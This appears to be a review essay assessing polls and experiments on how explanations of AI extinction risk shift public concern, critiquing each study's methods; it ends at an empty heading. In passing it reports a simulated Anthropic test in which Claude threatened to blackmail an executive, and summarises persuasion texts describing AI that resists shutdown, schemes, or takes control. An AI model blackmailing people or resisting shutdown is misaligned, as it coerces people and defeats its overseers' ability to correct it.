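Most Americans express concern about AI threatening human survival when a pollster raises it, but hardly any bring up AI themselves. They may not really believe AI could kill everyone, and express concern only because it seems the sensible answer. Or they may believe it but see nothing they can do, so they think about problems that somebody might solve.

When YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of extinction, 17% chose AI, almost twice the 9% of Rethink Priorities' respondents who thought of it themselves. YouGov's respondents mostly chose only two causes, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' named three, which should have made YouGov's figure lower. Listing AI should also have made little difference if people simply disbelieved in the danger. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests that people may find the danger plausible once someone mentions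 it, or may have already thought of it but feared that it would look silly. Either explanation would mean that some people who don't mention AI take the danger seriously.

Americans also give surprisingly high numbers when researchers ask for a probability. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was around 15%, though the most common answer was only about 1%. Someone who acted on a 15% chance of extinction would hardly rank AI below gasoline prices as a concern. Many respondents probably had not thought about the probability before the survey and did not think about it again. Their estimates reflect a weak belief in the danger, but that is different from thinking it impossible.

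Not mentioning a danger unprompted is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe in it. In July 2026, only 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change as the country's most important problem, but this doesn't show that the other 99% think climate change isn't real. Gallup also asks about the most important problem "today", so a person who expects superintelligence to be deadly in 20 years could reasonably name the cost of living instead.

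The best evidence for helplessness comes from Pew's July survey, in which 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. That was the highest figure among the survey's 12 policy areas; the next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. A voter who fears AI but trusts neither party to deal with it has little reason to call it a voting issue. But people would also answer "neither" if they didn't know what the parties proposed or had never thought about AI policy.

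Voters do not seem to feel helpless about AI in general. About four in ten want Congress to make AI laws a high priority, which suggests they think something can be done. They also react strongly when they have something nearby to oppose. Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike it when political leaders support building data centres in their area, and 43% dislike it a lot. Their objections may have more to do with electricity bills than with superintelligence, though, so people could feel able to stop a data centre but powerless to prevent extinction.

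Helplessness is a poor explanation for the British result. Rethink Priorities asked which causes of extinction were most likely, not which mattered most or what anyone should do about them. People who feel powerless against a danger can still name it. A quarter of respondents named asteroids, solar flares and similar threats, which an ordinary person can do nothing about.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes other explanations, arguing that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers they have never experienced. Avoidance of death may well make people ignore a campaign, but it can't explain why so few Britons named AI in particular, since about nine in ten respondents were willing to list three ways for humanity to die out. Lack of experience better explains why AI ranked below war and pandemics. But cosmic events came up almost three times as often as AI,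 and nobody alive has experienced an asteroid strike that threatened humanity.

The paper's remarks on films may explain more. Films such as *The Terminator* have made hostile machines familiar, but the paper warns that they may also lead audiences to associate an AI takeover with supervillains rather than serious politics. People who think this way would know the story and still not mention it when asked to name a real danger. Such disbelief would be mild and could weaken when a pollster lists AI alongside nuclear war.

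The surveys fit this mild disbelief better than firm rejection or helplessness, but they don't test it directly. Researchers could test it by first asking people an open question about which dangers worry them. They could then ask the same people how likely they think extinction from AI is, whether they had considered it before, and whether anyone could prevent it. If helplessness keeps people quiet, then among those who think extinction is likely, those who think someone could prevent it should have mentioned AI more often than those who don't.

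## Studies that question people before and after an explanation

The polls discussed so far record what people think when nobody has explained the danger to them. In three other studies, people read, watched or heard a warning about AI extinction risk, and many gave more worried answers afterwards than before. But none had a comparison group, and people who want the public to take the danger seriously helped to run all three.

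### News items and videos

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory began testing how news coverage of AI extinction risk affected the views of 500 American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Then they read an article or watched a video and answered both questions again. The material included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk and a 500-word explainer from Vox.

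Afterwards, 40% of participants on average either listed AI for the first time or ranked it higher than before, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. The share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did. Women also responded more strongly than men, by 4.3 points, and people with a bachelor's degree responded more strongly than people with other levels of education, by 3 points.

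The 40% is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch had named AI beforehand, so at least about half of participants must still have left it off their lists minutes after a warning that it could end humanity. Georgiadis also counted everyone whose answer rose and treated everyone whose answer fell as unaffected. People who rank three guesses twice will sometimes rank them differently for no reason, so the 40% includes random rises without subtracting random falls. The rise in the average estimate is more reliable because random rises and falls cancel out.

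The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven items, and added a question asking people to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

| News item | Newly listed AI or ranked it higher | Rise in average estimate | Rise in average concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
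| Time, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that warnings work better when they come from an outlet people trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With 50 people per item, the 22-point gap between The Economist and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the Fox video raised the average estimate about as much as The Economist did. The items also differed in content, so the outlet's reputation may have mattered little.

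Concern rose equally after both Time articles, but Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate by 11 points and the other raised it by only about 4. For several items, the median estimate moved much less than the average, so much of the rise in the average may come from a few people whose estimates changed a lot.

A rise of 1.5 on a ten-point scale is noticeable but hardly amounts to alarm. When a reader of the original summary objected to giving people a new nightmare, someone from the Observatory replied that they hadn't heard of anyone "stressing out much" after receiving the information. Though meant to reassure, the reply counts against the idea that the explanation frightens most people.

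This is early work, and more Americans now name AI as a likely cause of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking Americans on Prolific for the three most likely causes. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, after the summer's incidents. If somebody repeated the study today, far more people would already have AI on their lists, so fewer could add it after the explanation.

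The 34% is also much higher than the share who mention AI to Gallup, but the Observatory raises the subject of extinction in its question. The Observatory doesn't consider the figure very meaningful, since some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously. Prolific's users also aren't typical Americans. A commenter on the Observatory's first summary warned that they are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

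### Three minutes of reading

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson says he found it hard to get ordinary people to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously, but these conversations gave him the impression that sceptics did not understand the risks, rather than understanding them and disagreeing. To find out what might persuade people, he gave short texts to 80 Americans recruited through Prolific and 20 of his friends and family.

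Each person read one of four texts:

- a summary of experts' warnings;
- an explanation of how an AI might take its goals too literally and seek resources or resist being switched off in order to achieve them;
- an analogy in which an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company must hire an adult to run it, and can't tell honest candidates from schemers;
- a story in which companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody can take control back.

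Participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including the questions. Afterwards, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks: 27% slightly, 31% moderately and 21% much more. Another 19% reported no change and 2% were less concerned. Eighty percent said they had become more supportive of regulation.

Wilson did not measure people's concern before the reading. He asked them afterwards whether it had "impacted" their concern, which is much weaker evidence than asking how concerned they were before and after. To answer, people have to remember how worried they were a few minutes earlier, and most had probably never put a number on it. The question also suggests that the reading should have had an effect, and someone who wants to be helpful can simply tick "slightly more concerned". If the same question were asked twice, that person would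 have to remember their first answer and deliberately give a higher one.

The answer options also made a rise in concern more likely. Of the five options, one was for less concern, one for no change, and three for more concern, so random answers would have put about 60% of people in the more concerned group. Wilson's participants surely didn't all answer at random, but the 79% should be compared with that 60% rather than zero.

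Even an honest answer wouldn't show how worried a participant was. Someone who went from no concern to very little could truthfully report being slightly more concerned, and so could someone who was already very worried. The 79% figure is therefore consistent with most participants being alarmed at the end, or with hardly any being alarmed.

In Wilson's analysis, the statistic Cohen's f measures how much the four groups differed from each other. It would be close to zero if all four texts had raised concern sharply but equally, so it can't show whether reading any of them had an effect. Wilson nevertheless treats its moderate size as confirmation that the texts had a moderate effect on concern.

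The pilot is better designed for comparing texts, because Wilson assigned people to them at random. The story of gradual loss of control left 68% of its readers moderately or much more concerned, the highest share for any text. The lowest was 40%, for the text on literal goals, which comes closest to the technical core of the basic explanation. But with only 25 readers per text, each person accounts for four percentage points, and Wilson found that differences this large could easily be due to chance. He also didn't check whether anyone had understood the texts, so the pilot doesn't test his impression that sceptics simply lack understanding.

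### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked the same questions twice. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. According to The Tech (2026), a student newspaper, he said that people should certainly be concerned "before the crabs start winning IMO gold medals", then showed headlines about AI systems winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that chatbots may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

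Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede them. Among the 89 people whom Kestin and Soares could match across both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Before the event, 93% already agreed with the CAIS statement, so that share had little room to grow, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

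The people who knew least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people. It leaves out the one attendee who had never heard the arguments, whose estimate must also have risen for the totals to add up.

| How much they had heard before | People | Rose | Same | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
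| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

This is the best evidence in the three studies that an explanation changes newcomers' minds more than other people's. Prior familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, so lower starting estimates don't seem to explain the difference. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most.

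The groups are tiny, though. Nine out of 15 is 60%, but chance alone could produce that result if the true share among similar people were anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths. None out of ten experts is consistent with a true share of up to about 30%, so the experts may not differ from the people who had heard a great deal. Kestin and Soares also consider the evidence weak that experts became less worried.

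They also waited until after the event to ask people how familiar they were with the arguments. Somebody who had just heard several new and convincing points might realise how little they had known, and answer "a little" instead of "a moderate amount". People who learned nothing new might rate their familiarity higher. This would make newcomers appear to change their views more than they did. Asking the question beforehand would have avoided the problem.

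#### Who came and who dropped out

The Harvard audience was far from representative of the public. Harvard University's *Harvard Science Book Talk* (2026) advertised the event under the book's subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and stated that the race to build such AI had "put us on the path to extinction". Anyone who came had probably already seen the book's conclusion and found it interesting enough to attend.

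Nearly half of the matched group had heard a great deal about the arguments or considered themselves experts. Only 4 of the 89 were undergraduates, while 45 worked outside academia and 13 were retired. Their average estimate before the talk was above 50%, compared with 16% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. However, the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Because the group had so few beginners and was already so worried, the event was a poor test of how ordinary people respond when they first hear the basic explanation.

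Many answers are also missing. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second. Forty people answered only the first, perhaps because they had to catch a train or because the talk had irritated them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4. They would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average to cancel the rise. The missing answers could therefore make the effect look larger than it was, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

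#### What the wide answer ranges hide

Kestin and Soares asked people to choose one of seven ranges rather than give an exact percentage. The analysis used the midpoint of each range, so "40–60%" became 50% and "60–80%" became 70%. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would therefore count as having risen by 20 points, while someone who moved from 41% to 59% would count as not having changed.

The use of ranges matters most for the paper's most striking result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and here it could only jump from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. A few people moving above 60% might have been enough to cause that jump. The number who put the risk at 40% or more rose from about 51 to about 58 out of 89, a net gain of only seven people. The average rise of 6.4 points gives a fairer idea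 of the event's effect, though it also depends on the midpoints.

The ranges could also hide small changes among the 54 people who seem not to have moved. Some may have become a little more worried and others a little less.

#### The speaker as co-author

Soares and Kestin, who wrote the paper on the talk's effect, were not disinterested judges of the result. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book it was based on, and leads an organisation that campaigns on the issue. Kestin moderated the event. Both were in the room when the audience answered the second survey.

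The paper deserves credit for publishing its exact questions, the number of people who dropped out and the unflattering result for experts, but its interpretation is more generous than the data require. Of the 35 people who moved, 29 went up. The paper calculates that this pattern is 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting explanation than if people had been equally likely to move either way. That is strong evidence against chance, but the pattern would look the same if people had moved up out of politeness.

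They also argue that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which suggests that they had truly changed their beliefs. This is reasonable but weak evidence. Hearing an articulate speaker argue for an hour can make people surer of their answers even if the argument is wrong, and people who report a higher estimate to please the speaker may well report more confidence too.

### What remains after these objections

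Despite these doubts, people's estimates probably do rise modestly right after an explanation. The two studies that measured estimates twice found similar average increases, 6.8 points in the Observatory's and 6.4 points at Harvard, even though one group started at 13.5% and the other at 50.5%. Random error would not raise the average so consistently across different countries, materials and audiences. A demand effect could, however, and shifts are smaller in experiments with a comparison group.

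The studies give less support to the claim that the explanation changes most people's views. In the Observatory's study, 60% of participants neither added AI to their list nor ranked it higher, and at Harvard 61% chose the same range as before. Only Wilson found that a large majority had become more worried, and his was the one study that asked people to judge their own change. His method is the most likely reason for the difference, although the other studies' cruder measures could have missed people who changed slightly.

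Suggestive evidence from one audience at one event indicates that newcomers change their views most. This makes sense, because people who have heard an argument before have already had a chance to be persuaded by it. Newcomers are also the group that matters to campaigners, since most of the public has heard far less about AI extinction risk than the people who came to hear Soares.

### Whether the change lasts

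None of the three studies questioned its participants again weeks later. The Observatory did not investigate how long its effect lasted, though it cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Half may be too optimistic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

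Over longer periods, little of the effect may remain. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in Britain discuss policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. When they contacted 2,782 of these people again 5 to 10 months later, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect from 12.9 points to 1.9.

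If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point rise faded at the same rate as these effects, about 2.5 points would remain after a month and less than one point after ten. The comparison is rough because neither study was about AI extinction risk. People who have learned about the danger may notice later news stories that seem to confirm it, which could sustain their concern. They may also hear rebuttals or stop thinking about it.

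One result from Harvard fits the idea that the effect fades. Attendees who had already heard a great deal about the danger arrived with estimates no higher than those of attendees who had heard only a little, although their estimates should have been higher if explanations had a permanent effect. After the event, the less familiar attendees tended to give higher estimates. The others may once have been just as impressed and calmed down since. But people who know little about AI and still choose to attend such a talk may be unusually worried to begin with, and a survey from a single evening cannot show which explanation is correct.

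## Experiments with a comparison group

People who read a warning about AI extinction risk end up slightly more worried than people who read something else. In experiments that gave different texts to different people, the average shift was about 1% to 7% of the answer scale. In the survey that tested the most arguments, about two-thirds of readers didn't change their estimate.

### Ten arguments and a dummy

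The most direct test comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Nathan Young and a colleague had collected the arguments for AI risk on the group's wiki and wanted to know whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their "small and scrappy" poll of about 570 Americans over four rounds, with about 500 in the main one.

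Participants first estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or a substantial loss of human power. Each then read one of eleven arguments, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate.

In the main round, 20% of the 500 people raised their estimate (roughly 100), 15% lowered it (roughly 75) and 65% repeated it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3 points, from 24%. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so even the direction of the effect is not quite certain.

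Half of participants gave a starting estimate of 11% or less, which left plenty of room for alarm to increase. A commenter on the survey suspected that even 11% overstates what people really believe.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction as the others, "Here is an argument that advanced AI technology might threaten humanity", but the rest was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. Its readers therefore get the same hint about what the researchers expect as readers of the real arguments, which they would not get from an article about bicycles. If a real argument raises estimates more than the dummy does, the real argument's content is probably the reason.

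Eight of the ten real arguments raised estimates more than the dummy argument about music did, and two raised them less. But participants found only two of the real arguments more compelling than the dummy. All eleven arguments received average ratings between 2 and 3.

Some readers may have agreed that AI will change music without noticing that this is no reason to fear extinction. Others probably chose a number in the middle without much thought. When people call an argument compelling, that is poor evidence that it has persuaded them. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero. Campaigners who judge a message by how many people call it convincing could easily choose one that changes nobody's mind.

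The 1.3-point gain is also only a before-and-after change for the real arguments. AI Impacts did not subtract the dummy's effect, so the arguments' content may have contributed more or less than 1.3 points.

### How the answer format changed the numbers

AI Impacts had people give their estimates in a text box, on a slider or by pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. People using the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice without remembering it. Some of the rises and falls in the survey are therefore likely to come from imprecise use of the slider rather than changes of opinion.

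People who used the buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. Young suggests that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made such low answers seem more acceptable. The public's estimates of the danger therefore depend partly on how researchers collect them.

The buttons should also have missed small changes in people's views, as the wide ranges in the Harvard study did. But people who used the buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. AI Impacts found this surprising and did not explain it.

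### Which arguments worked best

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control: people's own aims diverging, AI leading to catastrophic tools, and events moving too fast. The arguments that raised them next most were about powerful new AI systems, which might act like a second species, competently pursue their own aims, or leave humans inferior. The basic explanation belongs mainly to this second group.

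Arguments that AI systems are black boxes, that AI's impact will be large, or that many AI systems will interact in dangerous ways did poorly. So the premise that engineers don't understand how AI systems work, which is part of the basic explanation, persuaded few people on its own. The pattern was similar in Wilson's pilot, where a story about gradually handing over control did best and a more technical account of AI goals did worst.

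Neither ranking is reliable. If AI Impacts divided its 500 participants evenly, about 45 people read each argument and only around 16 of them changed their estimates, so a few different answers could have reordered the list. Still, the weak arguments were roughly the ones that Young and his colleague had expected to do badly.

The appeal to expert opinion came last, below even the dummy. This is weak evidence about how people react to the CAIS statement and its famous signatories, because the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and the CAIS statement contains no such number. As a commenter noted, someone who had just answered 20% would learn from the text that experts were less worried, and could sensibly lower their estimate.

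### People who hear both sides

The first round of the survey had a very different result. Only 40 people took part, and each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who became less worried still described the argument as fairly compelling.

This round was small, but its result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go up or down, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall. The counterarguments are the obvious explanation for the difference. However, Young and his colleague did not randomly assign people within one round to see them or not, so something else about the first group could have contributed.

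Americans who read a warning about extinction can also hear a president call it a hoax or a computer scientist call superintelligence a fairy tale. They also hear about AI's benefits. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation. Studies in which people read only the case for alarm therefore probably overstate the effect the same explanation would have outside the study.

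Counterarguments don't always lower people's estimates. Kestin put several to Soares at Harvard, and the audience's estimates still rose. Soares could answer each one, while participants in the AI Impacts survey saw objections without replies. The commenter proposed following every counterargument with a response. That might cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection and leave the effect of the argument itself, or it might just make estimates rise again. If people tend to side with whoever speaks last, neither the rise without counterarguments nor the fall with them shows what people would think after considering the whole debate.

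### Long essays in 2016

A single argument may not be enough to change someone's mind. In September 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Scott Alexander ran the *AI Persuasion Experiment* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, asking readers to read a whole essay and report how concerned they were about AI risk. He invited everyone to take part, especially people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid, and more than 3,600 people did.

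Each participant read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four explained AI risk: an article from the website Wait But Why, a draft list of questions and answers by Alexander, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by Sean Carroll, discussed whether we live in a computer simulation and served as the comparison text. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. Seventy per cent said they had read the whole essay.

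Alexander worried that people who had just given a number would raise it to please him, so he asked only about half of them for their views before they read the essay. Both halves changed in the same way. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports that concern rose by an average of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than Carroll's readers, but the difference was less than one point, since the averages for all five essays were between 5 and 6.

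None of the four AI essays did significantly better than the others. Cantor noted in the comments that his was about a fifth as long as the rest. If he is right, campaigners may gain little by writing longer essays.

The readers' other answers show which parts of the argument they found hardest to accept.

| How likely, on a scale from 1 to 10 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
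| It will become superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It will become superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence would defeat humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Participants already tended to think that a superintelligence would turn hostile and win. They were less sure that anyone would build human-level AI this century, a doubt that has become harder to defend since 2016. A commenter who searched the data found four participants who gave the maximum score to human-level AI arriving, turning hostile and winning, but rated their own concern at only 1 or 2. Another commenter pointed out that one question told people to assume no particular effort to prevent the outcome, so these four may have been less concerned because they expected somebody to prevent it.

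#### A month later

Alexander was also one of the few researchers to check whether the effect lasted. In October, *AI Persuasion Followup Survey* (Alexander, 2016) asked the same people to answer again without rereading anything. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and readers of every AI essay were still significantly more concerned than Carroll's readers. That is a larger share than remained a month after the British chatbot conversations about politics.

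Only 2,347 of the 3,627 original participants came back. If people who disliked their essay were more likely to stay away, the effect would seem more lasting than it was. Those who returned were also still reading a blog that discussed AI risk, which may have kept them thinking about the subject.

#### Alexander's readers and the public

These readers did not represent the public well. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate over AI risk, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. Many liked Alexander's writing, and one commenter wondered whether the result would hold if "someone less beloved" ran the experiment. The same commenter thought that people could tell whether they had been given the comparison essay, and that those given an AI essay might have agreed out of politeness. Alexander replied that some of Carroll's readers had complained that they couldn't see how their essay related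 to AI risk. They evidently didn't realise that it was there for comparison, but they had noticed that it wasn't trying to persuade them about AI.

The roughly 1,000 participants who knew only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more concerned. Alexander concluded that this wasn't much different from the average of 0.5, but that average includes these participants, who made up 38% of the total. If both figures describe the same population, everyone else became only about 0.3 points more concerned, less than half as much, which fits the pattern at Harvard.

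### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments on warnings about extinction tested some critics' argument that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing social biases. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on 10,800 people from Prolific between February and June 2024. All three included Americans, and the second also included 1,500 people in Britain.

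Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines each, with a short opening text under every headline. One group read only about AI's existential risks, another only about its immediate harms and the third only about its benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences between the groups would come from the content of the headlines rather than the quality of the writing.

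People who saw the headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe than the comparison group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, which had 4,800 participants. A difference of 0.25 would result if one person in four raised their rating by one point and the others didn't change theirs.

Participants in the third experiment also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where the difference was 0.31. This is a smaller fraction of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction was necessary because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would appear to be confirmed by chance at the usual significance threshold.

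Hoes and Gilardi describe the result as increased concern, but the question was how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, not how much it worried them. After the first experiment, they noticed that the question might mix up likelihood and impact, and they asked about the two separately in the later ones. The headlines reported that AI might be dangerous without giving the full argument, so they are closer to ordinary news than to the basic explanation.

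#### Why worry about present harms did not fall

Whichever headlines they read, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing these harms. In the second, they rated the harms' impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher.

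One explanation is that people can worry about existential risks without worrying less about immediate ones. Their answers about the two formed separate clusters, which suggests that they see them as different subjects. The University of Zurich's account of the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reports that people distinguish between theoretical dangers and specific problems but take both seriously. A story about a powerful and dangerous AI may also make people think AI is more likely to take jobs or spread lies.

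The rating scales may also have contributed to this result, because a participant can give every danger a high score. Newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited budgets, so they have to choose between dangers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence that extinction stories do not distract individuals from present harms, but notes that the stories could still draw funding, expertise and regulators' attention away from those harms.

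Warning people about extinction doesn't seem to make them care less about deepfakes or jobs, which is reassuring for campaigners who prefer to talk about extinction. The warning also didn't make extinction people's main worry.

### Whether human-like language causes the alarm

People who explain the danger of AI often describe it as "wanting" something or "resisting" its makers. Critics say this language gives people false ideas about what a computer program is. If the wording were what alarmed people, a drier description might not alarm them.

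Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the effect of wording on Americans recruited through Prolific who had no background in computer science. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. Each text had two versions. One version of the language-model text stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them.

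The wording made little or no difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes the team measured, including whether people expected humans to lose control of AI and whether they thought AI was good for society. The result for the remaining outcome was unclear. The texts were neutral introductions to the technology, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning about extinction would be less frightening in drier language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that describing hypothetical AI agents in human terms may make them more vivid, but says that nobody has established this.

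Pictures may have as little effect as wording. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a message about social progress with one that presented AI as a Pandora's box. People who saw the first message supported AI more. It made no difference whether the message came with an image of a menacing AI from a film, a friendly household robot or no image at all.

#### A packet of warnings

Hou and colleagues also gave 100 people a packet about the dangers of AI to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. The packet contained parts of a paper on catastrophic risks, a news article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report by Anthropic on a simulated test in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive.

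After reading the packet, people viewed AI's impact on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data. The answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none, and the answers about AI's impact on society were about 147,000 times more probable.

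The result for loss of human control, the outcome closest to the basic explanation, was inconclusive, possibly because of the questions. The team used different statements about losing control before and after the reading, so if people found the later statements harder to agree with, the team could have missed a real increase in concern. They asked the same question about society both times.

Inattention is a less likely reason. Participants took a short test after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of the nine questions correctly. Only three people in this group failed. One question asked what "goal drift" means, so most readers probably understood at least some of the reasoning, not just the headlines. But choosing the right definition from four options is easier than restating an argument.

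The experiment had four other groups, but the researchers judged the packet's effect only by comparing its readers' answers before and after they read it. The result therefore has the same weakness as the studies without a comparison group.

Participants also described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the packet. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, which researchers usually consider weak. If the effect is real, describing AI in human terms may be partly a result of alarm about it rather than a cause.

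### How large the effects are

The table gives each average shift as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. It leaves out Hou and colleagues, whose Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence but not how far people's answers shifted.

| Experiment | Text | Question | Average shift | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main round | One argument | Probability of catastrophe, 0–100% | 1.3 points | 1% |
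| Slate Star Codex | One essay | Concern, 1–10 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Slate Star Codex, a month later | None | Concern, 1–10 | about 0.3 | 3% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Five headlines | AI's capability, 1–5 | 0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Five headlines | AI's capability, 1–5 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Five headlines | AI's capability, 1–10 | 0.31 | 3% |

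Only Hoes and Gilardi's figures are differences from a comparison group. The others are changes over time, although Alexander's comparison essay shows that the change he found can't be due entirely to taking part in the study. The questions also differ, and it is probably easier to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe than that it will. The gap between 1% and 7% therefore doesn't prove that headlines work better than arguments.

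These shifts are about as large as those from ordinary political messages. Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes three experiments in which 4,829 Americans read either a short message about a policy, such as a smoking ban, or an unrelated text. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, the messages moved support by a few points on a scale from 0 to 100. The case for AI extinction risk thus seems about as persuasive as a decent argument for a carbon tax. If it frightened most people who understood it, it should be much more persuasive than that.

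The average estimate at Harvard rose about five times as much as in the AI Impacts survey. Besides self-selection, one reason may be that Soares could answer the audience's objections. In research on political persuasion by chatbots, the UK's AI Security Institute found the greatest effects in sustained conversations full of information. A long conversation about extinction risk might therefore change people's minds more than reading a text, but these experiments tested only reading.

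On average, participants became a little more worried, though nearly all of them had room to become much more so. The typical starting estimate in the AI Impacts survey was 11%, Alexander's readers started near the middle of the scale, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants considered extinction less likely than everyday harms.

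## Tests of extinction messages against other AI worries

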